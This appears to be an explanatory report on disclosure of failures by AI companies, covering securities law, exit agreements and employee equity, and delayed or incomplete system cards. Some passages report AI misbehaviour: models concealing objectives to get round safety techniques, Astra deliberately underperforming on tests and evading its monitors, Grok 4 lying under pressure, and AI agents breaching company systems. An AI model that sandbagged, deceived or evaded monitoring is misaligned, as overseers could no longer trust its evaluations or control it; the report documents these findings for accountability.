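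Employees have a right to some information when a private company pays them in shares. SEC Rule 701 lets companies do this without registering the shares for public sale. A company that issues more than $10 million in shares this way in 12 months must give the recipients financial statements and a description of the risks. This could have required a company in OpenAI's position to describe its security risks to new recipients of equity, but not to the public. Companies can also make employees keep the documents confidential. Penalties have been small. In 2018 the SEC fined Credit Karma, a personal finance company, $160,000 for failing to provide the information.

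Breach-notification laws apply to both private and listed companies. Every US state has one, but they protect people whose personal data has been exposed, not investors or the public. California's law, for example, covers a person's name together with a social security number, and account details together with a password. It doesn't cover notes about the design of an AI model. European law applies to a broader range of personal data and generally gives a company 72 hours to inform the regulator, but it doesn't cover trade secrets either.

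By contrast, OpenAI disclosed an exposure of customer data in the same period. On 20 March 2023 it took ChatGPT offline because a software bug was showing some users the titles of other people's conversations. Four days later it published an explanation and admitted that the bug had also exposed some subscribers' payment details. Unlike the forum breach, the bug was visible to customers and exposed data over which they had legal rights. The two cases suggest that disclosure depends more on what is exposed, and to whom, than on whether the company is private.

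The remaining duties are contractual. Large investors in private companies often negotiate for regular accounts, a right to inspect the books, or a seat on the board. These rights can be stronger than an ordinary shareholder's, because an investor with a director on the board can ask follow-up questions. But investors normally have to keep what they learn confidential, and a fund that owns shares would also lose money by publicizing a breach.

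### Google's silence about Google+

Google's parent company, Alphabet, was already listed when Google faced a similar decision, so the case helps test whether listing makes much difference. In March 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+. Since 2015 the flaw had let outside app developers read profile information that users had not made public. It affected as many as 500,000 accounts. Google fixed the flaw but did not tell users or investors.

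The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw on 8 October 2018, about seven months after Google found it, citing internal documents and people who knew about the matter. In one of the documents, a memo to senior executives, Google's legal and policy staff warned that disclosure would probably attract immediate interest from regulators and comparisons with Facebook, which was then in trouble because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of its users. An internal committee decided against notifying users, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, knew of the plan.

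Google answered on the day of the article that it had found no evidence that any developer had misused the data. It also said it could not tell which users to notify or suggest anything they could do. The lack of evidence meant little, because Google kept the relevant logs for only two weeks and so could not know what had happened during most of the three years.

Google's case fits the definition of concealment better than OpenAI's breach does. Users had a strong claim to know that their private information had been open to strangers, and the memo shows that fear of regulators was part of the discussion. That fear may not have decided the matter, because the reasons Google gave could have led to the same decision.

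Investors sued, citing Alphabet's quarterly reports of April and July 2018, in which the company said its risk factors had not materially changed. A trial judge dismissed the suit, but a federal appeals court revived its central part in 2021. The court reasoned that warning of a risk as merely possible can mislead investors if the risk has already come true. In February 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to settle the suit while denying wrongdoing, and no court ever decided whether it had broken the law.

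Securities law did not prevent the silence. Alphabet's lawyers knew the company's duties well, but it still kept quiet until a newspaper obtained the memo. The settlement came nearly six years after the discovery and amounted to less than two days of Alphabet's 2023 profit. The company paid it, rather than the executives who had made the decision, so current shareholders in effect compensated people who had bought shares in 2018. Users settled separately for $7.5 million.

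The visible cases are mostly ones where the duty failed, because failures that companies disclosed under it don't produce lawsuits and rarely make news. These cases therefore don't show that the duty achieves nothing. Google, which had hidden one flaw in Google+, disclosed the next within weeks of finding it. That flaw, introduced in November 2018, exposed profile information from 52.5 million accounts to app developers, and Google announced it on 10 December. The law had not changed in between, but journalists, politicians and plaintiffs' lawyers were now watching Google+, and another hidden flaw would have been very damaging if it had come out.

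Item 1.05 might not have changed the outcome had it existed in March 2018. Google could have argued that the flaw was a weakness, not an incident, because nobody was known to have exploited it, or that it was immaterial to a company of Alphabet's size. The investors' case rested on the quarterly reports, but in May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead, as PLI's *Two Major ACT (Advance, Clarify and Transform) Proposed Rules* notes. A company hiding a failure would then less often have to either update its risk factors or risk misleading investors.

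### The listings of 2026

SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026. On 1 June, Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement and announced that it had done so (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI announced a week later that it had also submitted a confidential draft, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). SEC staff can comment on such drafts before the public sees them.

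Anthropic published its registration statement, Form S-1, on 26 October 2026. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), filed on 2 November, was an updated version of this document, not an incident report. It mainly added third-quarter results, which some critics had accused Anthropic of hiding in October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this implausible because 26 days was too little time to prepare the results to the required standard. He correctly predicted that they would appear in the next amendment, which was filed five days after he wrote.

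In the amendment, Anthropic also told investors that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster AI progress, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Meeting the definition would trigger extra safety rules. Anthropic based the warning on internal estimates that outsiders could not have produced. A share sale can lead a company to disclose this sort of information before anything has gone wrong.

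About 90 of the roughly 300 pages in the October version of Anthropic's SEC filing dealt with risks. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). The words "have been" matter after the Google+ case because they disclose to investors that the risk has already come true, although not when, how often or with what result. Anthropic also warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that it might therefore become less able to measure how well-behaved they are (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

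Readers disagreed about how candid these risk disclosures were. Nolan called them perhaps the wildest ever from a company preparing to list. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played down the danger considerably and treated misbehaving models mostly as an ordinary business problem. Both reactions are reasonable, because risk disclosures inform investors but also protect the company, since investors who bought after a warning will struggle to show that they were misled. The safest wording for the company is broad enough to cover many incidents without describing any.

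The S-1 carries a stronger legal threat than the reports that follow it. If it contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that it needed to include, people who bought the shares can generally recover losses from the company without proving intent to deceive. But its cover page states that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, so this law also works mainly by punishing companies afterwards.

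CBS News reported that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 well above the $83 offer price, and that the sale raised $81.3 billion. Anthropic now has the full duties of a listed company, including those under Item 1.05. Its first annual report should be due around the end of March 2027.

OpenAI may follow with an IPO in 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Ma quotes Altman as saying that the company was waiting because it had work to do on safety and alignment and on how the industry and governments could cooperate. If that is the true reason, concern about safety has, oddly, postponed the date when OpenAI must start reporting to public investors.

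These duties also weaken as a company grows. Anthropic had revenue of almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so an incident that cost it $50 million would equal about 0.3% of one quarter's revenue. The same loss could easily have been material when the company was small. The problem is worse for xAI and Google DeepMind, because SpaceX and Alphabet also have large businesses outside AI development. Materiality depends on what is important to investors, so a failure can endanger the public without being material.

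### Two later intrusions

OpenAI was still private in November 2025 when a hacker broke into Mixpanel, a company it used to analyse traffic on its website for developers. Mixpanel discovered the break-in on about 9 November and told OpenAI it was investigating. On 25 November, Mixpanel gave OpenAI the stolen data, which included the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some of OpenAI's business users. OpenAI told the public the next day, began notifying those affected and stopped using Mixpanel. It said no conversations, passwords or payment details had leaked.

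This was much faster than in 2023, although OpenAI was still not a listed company. The difference was that customers now needed a warning, because criminals could use the stolen addresses to send them convincing fake messages. The hacker had also taken data from other Mixpanel clients, so other companies knew about the breach and OpenAI could not have kept them quiet. OpenAI may also have become more open, but this case can't show that, because hiding the breach would have been pointless.

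In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic said that Cathedral had exaggerated the risk and broken the rules of its programme for rewarding people who report security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed security research standards.

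| Failure | Who knew before the public | Who revealed it | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google+ flaw, 2018 | An internal committee and senior executives | The Wall Street Journal, from leaked documents | About 7 months |
| OpenAI forum breach, 2023 | The board and the staff | Two anonymous sources, through The New York Times | At least 14 months |
| Mixpanel breach, 2025 | Mixpanel, then OpenAI | OpenAI | 1 day after OpenAI received the stolen data; about 17 days after Mixpanel found the break-in |
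| Cathedral's intrusion, 2026 | Cathedral; when Anthropic first knew is not public | Cathedral | Unknown |

The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI and the 2026 intrusion at Anthropic both reached employees' internal messages. The 2023 hacker did not want to be known, and OpenAI could keep the breach private. In 2026, Cathedral wanted publicity for its work, so Anthropic could dispute how serious the intrusion was but not whether it had happened. Each had a reason to slant its account of the severity, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares and Cathedral had a product to promote. Most of the evidence that would settle the dispute is in Anthropic's own systems.

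Anthropic has also disclosed a security problem without being forced to. In a risk report, it described an access path to several of its models that had stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the path gave access to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. A faster reporting deadline would not have shortened the weeks before that, because Anthropic had not yet discovered the problem.

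If Cathedral repeated its intrusion now, Anthropic would have to decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident was material. Because Cathedral would have taken no model weights and exposed only some customers' details, Anthropic could probably decide that the incident was not material. Item 1.05 would then require no report, and whether the public heard of the intrusion would again depend on Cathedral, the affected customers and Anthropic's own policy.

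## OpenAI's exit agreements and the pull of employee shares

A company has little control over what a firm like Cathedral says about it, but much more over what its own employees say, through their contracts and pay. Until May 2024, OpenAI used both to keep employees quiet after they left.

### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI paid its employees partly in units, share-like claims on the company's profits that vested as people worked there. A departing employee received a letter saying that anyone with vested units had to sign a release, a promise not to sue, within 60 days to keep them. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed on 17 May 2024 that the agreement OpenAI supplied for signing also forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Acknowledging that the agreement existed would also violate it.

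A contract normally needs each side to give something, but in return for lifelong silence, OpenAI only let departing employees keep units they had already earned. One employment lawyer told Vox, which published many of the documents on 22 May, that the threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual." A court might well have refused to enforce such an agreement, but employees had little time to find that out. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, and when one employee asked for another week to review them, OpenAI insisted on the deadline.

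Another former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped saying it could cancel his units and said instead that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. The two threats are nearly the same for an employee of a private company, because units that nobody may buy are worth little.

Signing the exit agreement did not remove the risk to former employees' equity, so they still had a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The founding documents of the holding company that managed staff equity let OpenAI reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed and choose who could sell in a tender offer.

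The ban on mentioning the agreement may have been the cleverest part, because outsiders could mistake enforced silence for contentment. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a proposal posted online at the end of May 2024, invited former employees who were free to criticise the company to say so publicly, so that outsiders could draw conclusions about those who said nothing. It dated the agreements to at least 2017 and put the number of people bound by them in the hundreds.

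The agreement itself stayed secret for a surprisingly long time, even though the former employees who knew of it had a personal grievance and, in many cases, a new job elsewhere. If, for illustration, an average of 100 former employees knew of it over five years, and the chance of exposure had reached one half by the end, each person's chance of revealing it would have been about 0.14% a year.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reversal

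Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later told The New York Times about the GPT-4 test in India, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. Time valued the equity at stake at about $2 million. He thought it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

Early accounts say that he gave up this equity, whereas 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him later, says that he risked it. The second description is safer, because OpenAI later promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity. But he expected to lose it when he decided, so his case still shows how much one person was willing to give up to be able to speak. His choice was rare, since most of the former employees in Piper's account gave in.

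OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone refused to sign. On 18 May, Sam Altman apologised for the provision and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, then chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

The documents make Altman's claim harder to believe. He had signed the holding company's founding documents on 10 April 2023, and Kwon had signed a letter containing the 60-day condition. The signatures don't prove that Altman knew, because chief executives do sign long legal documents without reading them closely. Todor Markov was one of the twelve former employees who tried to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit, and was working for Anthropic by then. According to Fortune, he told the court that Altman had "directly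 lied to employees" about his knowledge of the exit agreements.

Even by Kwon's account, OpenAI knew of the problem for about a month and announced a change only after Piper's article. By 22 May, it had promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing clauses unless they were mutual. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that most former employees would be free of the clause.

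After the reversal, Kokotajlo could criticise OpenAI, but he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. A former employee in his position can say that OpenAI is careless about safety, but may break a contract by publishing the test results that would prove it.

OpenAI also kept its power over share sales after the apology. In June 2024 it told employees that current and former staff would be able to participate equally in tender offers. But Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*, reported that the rules for that December's sale favoured current staff if sellers offered more shares than the buyer wanted. Current employees could sell up to $10 million each, while former employees could count on selling only $2 million. This was still an improvement on earlier offers, which had penalised people who left for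 competitors.

### The letter and the complaint

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Whistleblower Network News. The letter argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (also quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). It said that employees are among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stop them. It also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections do not help much, because they mostly cover illegal conduct and many of the risks in AI are not yet regulated.

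The signatories asked companies not to forbid criticism about risks or punish it by withholding vested pay. They also wanted employees to have an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and a culture that accepts open criticism. Their most contentious demand was that companies not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. A company would have trouble accepting this, because the employee would decide when the channels had failed, and documents about risks can contain trade secrets or details that help an attacker. But without such an exception, a company can ignore an internal warning and also keep it secret.

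Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They did so after the company had dropped the non-disparagement clause, so something else still worried them, perhaps their jobs, their equity or their relations with colleagues.

OpenAI whistleblowers also complained to the SEC. In a letter of 1 July 2024 to its chair, Gary Gensler, they asked the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from approaching regulators, the Associated Press (2024) reported. They wanted it to examine the old agreements and OpenAI's efforts to correct them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024). They alleged that OpenAI had made employees waive their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI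 replied that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

The complaint had a plausible legal basis even though OpenAI was private. In September 2023 the SEC had fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. On 1 August 2024 Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman, raising the concern that OpenAI's agreements might be stifling employees' disclosures to regulators (Grassley, 2024). No SEC penalty against OpenAI over the agreements has become public. A penalty would have protected people who report securities violations to the SEC, but not an employee who wanted to tell the public that a model had misbehaved.

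### Exit terms at other companies

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in mid-2024 that his company had never made vested equity depend on a promise not to criticise it. But it had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, which offer departing employees extra money, and in some contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had begun removing these terms on 1 June, two weeks after Piper's article.

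McCandlish also said that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and expressed regret that some earlier agreements had been unclear about this. A former employee objected that the agreement in question had been clear, since it explicitly prohibited any mention of its existence. Anthropic then acknowledged that it might have offered confidential agreements. Its terms were milder than OpenAI's, because employees who refused them gave up new money rather than money they had already earned. But the secrecy was similar, and Anthropic changed its practice only when the subject was in the news.

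Meta has gone further and enforced such a clause. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, had signed a severance agreement in 2017. When her critical memoir appeared in March 2025, Meta persuaded an arbitrator to order her to stop promoting it. The publisher, which was not bound by the agreement, kept selling the book, and it became a bestseller. Such publicity gives a company a reason not to enforce its clauses, but former employees can't count on that when they decide whether to speak.

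Google DeepMind has used a different restriction. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that the company had kept some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year after they left, while continuing to pay them. The restriction does not forbid criticism, but people still paid by Google have a clear financial reason to avoid criticizing it.

### What a disclosure costs a shareholder

Even when a company doesn't gag its employees, they still own shares, and if the company is private, they can sell them only when it allows. The company then decides how long their wealth depends on its reputation.

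Suppose an employee with $2 million in vested shares knows of a hidden failure, and disclosing it would cut the company's valuation by 5%. The employee would lose $100,000. If the company is worth $500 billion, its owners together would lose $25 billion, but the employee cares mostly about the $100,000. The people protected by the disclosure would not pay the employee anything.

The risk of dismissal may matter more than the risk to vested shares. If the employee also has $1 million in unvested shares and a 50% chance of dismissal, the expected loss rises by $500,000, before counting lost salary. Under OpenAI's old exit terms, a former employee with the same vested holding could have lost all $2 million for a critical remark. Dropping those terms therefore removed most of the financial penalty for former employees, but did much less for current ones.

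The 5% figure is invented and may be too high. A $2 million holding that fell as much as listed companies' shares do on average after a cyberattack would lose $14,400 if the company disclosed the attack promptly and $71,200 if outsiders discovered it. An AI company's value may depend more on trust than an average company's does, but many failures would barely affect that value.

Shares can also give employees a reason to favor disclosure if they can't sell soon. Suppose the valuation would fall by 20% if someone else exposed the failure after a cover-up. An employee who expects to hold the shares for years would then lose $400,000. If immediate disclosure would cost that employee $100,000, it is the cheaper course whenever the chance of later exposure is above 25%. An employee who plans to sell everything next month can ignore losses after the sale, and so has a reason to delay disclosure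 until then.

OpenAI's sales have become large enough for this to matter.

| OpenAI tender offer | Valuation | Size | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $157 billion | Up to $1.6 billion | Up to $10 million per person; units at least two years old |
| October 2025 | About $500 billion | $6.6 billion | Up to $30 million per person; two-year wait |
| August 2026 | $852 billion | About $7 billion | Open to current and former employees |

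More than 600 people sold shares in October 2025, for an average of about $11 million each, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. If bad news the week before had lowered the price by 5%, the sellers would have received $330 million less in total, or about $550,000 each. Someone considering a disclosure that week would have had to think about colleagues' money as well as their own. The figures for the August 2026 sale come from 李's *IPO前再套现*, which notes that OpenAI had planned the sale before its funding round in March. A company that schedules a sale months ahead knows equally early when bad news would be most unwelcome.

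### When shares make people freer

After employees sell shares, the incentive can reverse, because someone with $11 million in the bank can afford to be dismissed. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026. Anthropic completed a tender offer in April 2026 at a $350 billion valuation, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026).

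How free these people feel depends on what they have left. The roughly 75 people who reached the $30 million sale limit in October 2025 may still have had a great deal of OpenAI equity. But a given loss matters less to someone who is already rich. Losing $2 million would have taken most of what Kokotajlo's family owned, but it would have been less than a fifth of what an average seller in October 2025 received from that one sale, before tax.

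OpenAI used to make new employees wait twelve months before any equity vested. It cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), which adds that xAI had also shortened its wait. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told employees that the change would encourage new recruits to take risks. It may also help a recruit who raises a safety concern after four months, who would now keep some equity if dismissed, though they would still be unable to sell it.

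Some employees intend to give their shares away. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and other staff there have pledged shares worth billions of dollars. Employees who plan to donate their shares have less to gain personally from staying silent about a failure, but they may stay silent to protect the value of the donation. If disclosing a failure lowered the share price by 5%, a malaria charity promised $2 million in shares would lose $100,000.

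Private companies also control when employees can donate their equity. OpenAI allowed donations in 2021 and 2022 and then not for several years, which frustrated many staff, according to *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*. After the SoftBank sale of December 2024, OpenAI told employees to expect another chance soon, then postponed it indefinitely. Employees complained openly on Slack and at company meetings, so their equity evidently didn't stop them from criticising management internally.

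A few people have also spoken publicly against their own financial interest. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months as a researcher. The next morning he wrote that AI companies were overvalued and advised his former colleagues to sell if they could. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘I’m just stuck’* that Ho had about $700,000 in OpenAI shares, which he could not sell until the company had gone public and a further waiting period had passed. He thought OpenAI's valuation could plausibly halve, which would cost him about $350,000. He had also just founded a company to sell training data to AI developers, so the attention may have been useful to him.

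Ho was giving an opinion about competition and spending, not disclosing a failure. Kokotajlo and Markov came closer to disclosing one, because both made specific accusations about how OpenAI behaved. All three had left before they spoke publicly, and nobody knows how many others kept quiet to protect their shares.

### What a listing changes

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 removed much of its control over when employees can sell. On the first day of trading, its directors, officers, consultants, and current and former employees, except the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). At that Friday's closing price of $88.30, these shares were worth about $28 billion, almost twice the combined value of the three OpenAI sales in the table. It is not yet known how many they sold.

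Other shares are under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a certain time after a listing. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Holders can sell up to 303 million more shares from 15 December and another 303 million from 5 January 2027, with further releases on 19 January and 2 February. A release of 1.7 billion shares follows the annual results, and smaller ones continue over the year. Outside investors own some of these shares, but each date also gives employees a chance to sell, a little like a small tender offer.

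After the lock-up, an employee of a listed company no longer needs its permission to own less of it. Someone worried about safety can sell most of their shares, put the money elsewhere and speak later at little cost. This only works for people who sell before they learn of a failure. Insider-trading law forbids employees to sell while they know something material that the public does not, and listed companies usually also close trading to staff for some weeks around their results. An employee who discovers a serious hidden failure on Monday can't lawfully sell on Tuesday and disclose it on Wednesday. (Anti-fraud law limits private sales in a similar way, so a seller in a tender offer who knows of a hidden failure also takes a legal risk.)

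Employees of a listed company can sell their shares more freely, but they could also face more social pressure to keep quiet, because colleagues can see within minutes how much a disclosure has cost them. At a private company, nobody knows how a disclosure affected the valuation until the next funding round, and by then many other things have changed.

When Anthropic listed, it also gave employees other than the co-founders a class of shares that, according to its registration statement, carries no economic rights and votes only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If so, people whose savings depend on the share price can help overrule the trustees, who have no financial stake.

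OpenAI's employees still depend on tender offers to sell their shares, and Altman's decision to postpone a public listing to 2027 at the earliest prolongs that dependence. A listing may be the first chance to sell for someone like Ho, who left long before the two-year wait in the earlier sales would have ended.

### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to have measured whether equity makes employees of AI companies less likely to disclose failures. Researchers would need to know who was aware of a failure and how much equity each person held, and only the companies have that information.

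The closest evidence comes from accounting fraud. In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal studied listed companies that had misstated their accounts. These companies granted more stock options to ordinary employees while they were misreporting. Those that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblower allegations. This pattern is consistent with options discouraging employees from speaking up, and it suggests that some managers may have used them for that purpose.

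The study can't establish that the options caused the silence. Companies with inflated share prices may hand out more options for other reasons, and well-paid employees may have fewer grievances. Options also differ from the shares and units that AI companies grant. An option to buy at $100 is worth nothing on its expiry date if the share price is $95, whereas a share granted at $100 would still be worth $95. Ordinary shares could therefore have a weaker effect.

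There is also some evidence that financial security helps people speak up. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that workers reported more problems when US states raised unemployment benefits, which made losing a job less costly. If the same holds for AI researchers, there should be more disclosures in the months after a large tender offer than in the months before. Outsiders could test this roughly by comparing the dates of known disclosures and share sales, but there are still too few of either to learn much.

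## Models released before or without their safety reports

Employees can disclose only failures that somebody has found. AI companies racing to launch models have less time to look for failures, so they find fewer. They may also publish what they find weeks late, or never. The public then knows less, even if nobody decided to hide anything.

Suppose a new model has ten dangerous flaws, and testers have a 2% chance of finding each of them on any given day. They would find nearly all of them (about 97%) in 180 days, but only one or two in seven days. A report published after seven days could be entirely accurate and still make the model look much safer than a report published after 180 days, because the testers would not yet have discovered the other eight or nine flaws.

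### Less time to test

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week and had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the team responsible for the tests said the team had completed them, but that this was not the best way to do them. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

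The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that the first results were based on incomplete data, and that an analysis after the launch found GPT-4o too persuasive by OpenAI's internal standards. If so, OpenAI missed a failure because it rushed. But OpenAI's August report on GPT-4o rated the persuasion risk as medium, which was low enough for release, and the Journal's sources were anonymous.

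In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its latest models, whereas GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023. The paper's sources blamed competition for the change. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work, so a test lasting a few days might have missed them.

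OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. In the example above, testers would have to be about 26 times as productive to find as much in seven days as in 180. Automation might achieve that for failures testers already know how to look for, because a computer can run thousands of variations of a test overnight, but it helps less with kinds of failure nobody has thought of yet.

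### Late and missing reports

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on a model's testing and risks, when they release a major model. Google calls its version a model card. The table shows how long the public waited for these reports. If a company already had its test results at launch, any failure in them went undisclosed for at least that long.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Wait | Company's explanation |
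|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days | The card would also cover features not yet released |
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | None known; the card came out when OpenAI widened access |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | The first version was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card; some safety scores on 14 May 2025 | 30 days for the scores | Not a frontier model |
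| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | None known |

OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4o is partly reasonable. The voice features came later, and OpenAI said at launch that it had rated none of the model's catastrophic risks above medium. But outsiders had to take that rating on trust for almost three months.

Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro internally and would publish a model card once the model was generally available. But within days of the release, it opened the "experimental" version to everyone who used its free app. A flaw in an experimental model can do as much harm as one in a finished model if the same people use both.

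OpenAI said it would not publish a system card for GPT-4.1 because it was not a frontier model. The day after releasing the model, OpenAI promised in a post about its safety framework to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". It gave six earlier products as examples, including GPT-4o and deep research, whose cards had come out 87 and 23 days after release. OpenAI had some reason to treat GPT-4.1 differently, since it was less capable than the best models of the time, but OpenAI itself decided which models its promise covered.

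Grok 4 is the clearest of these cases, because xAI presented it as the most intelligent model in the world and published nothing about its safety at launch. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested it for dangerous capabilities. In the model card it eventually published, xAI reported that the model lied in 43% of cases on a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. Either xAI knew of this failure at launch in July and delayed disclosing it for six weeks, or it released the model before running the test.

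### The Astra dispute

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published a detailed report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the same day. But the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused the company of leaving out a risk assessment it had promised. Forlini (2026) reported the accusation on 14 September in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

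California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI published its framework in May. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July and Astra in September without assigning any of them the risk tiers that the framework describes. The group was most concerned about loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

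The commitment in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is less definite than the charge suggests. OpenAI says that when it launches a model it publishes "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting". It doesn't expressly promise to publish the tiers, and says it uses them "where appropriate and practicable". The framework sets out tiers for three of its four risk categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It has none for the fourth, harmful manipulation, so OpenAI had no tier to assign. OpenAI also calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

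OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" it was complying with the law. It said its approach was still based on an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and that the new document explained how its practices fit the legal requirements. The Midas Project answered that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

Readers of the system card missed very little about cyberattacks. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", the highest level in its older policy, because the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The description of Tier 3, the highest tier in the new framework, is almost the same.

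Readers can't make the same translation for loss of control. To reach Tier 2, a model must roughly match a human expert at long, complex tasks and reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI reported that, when testers instructed it to, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without its monitors noticing and could sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks. In a simulation of more than 54,000 ordinary coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

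A published tier would have shown whether OpenAI counts "sometimes, when instructed" as reliable evasion. OpenAI says it reviews the tiers when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, so outsiders need them to check that decision. They also can't tell whether OpenAI never assigned a tier or assigned one and didn't publish it.

Astra is a weak example of concealment because OpenAI volunteered evidence that its own monitors could fail. It is also a weak example of haste. OpenAI left out the tiers three times in about three months, probably because it had decided to keep reporting under its older policy, not because it ran out of time before one launch.

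No court or regulator has publicly ruled on the charge. OpenAI amended the card several times in September. It added a warning on 9 September that a lack of observed failures does not show that Astra is reliable in every setting, and it corrected some medical test scores on 22 September. None of the changes it listed up to 29 September added risk tiers.

The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February, saying that the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex lacked safeguards that OpenAI's own policy required. OpenAI denied the accusation, and the attorney general's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating. California did sue OpenAI on 16 November, but over an attack by its AI agents on another company. In the introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state blames a culture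 that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, but does not mention the missing tiers.

### How strong the pressure is

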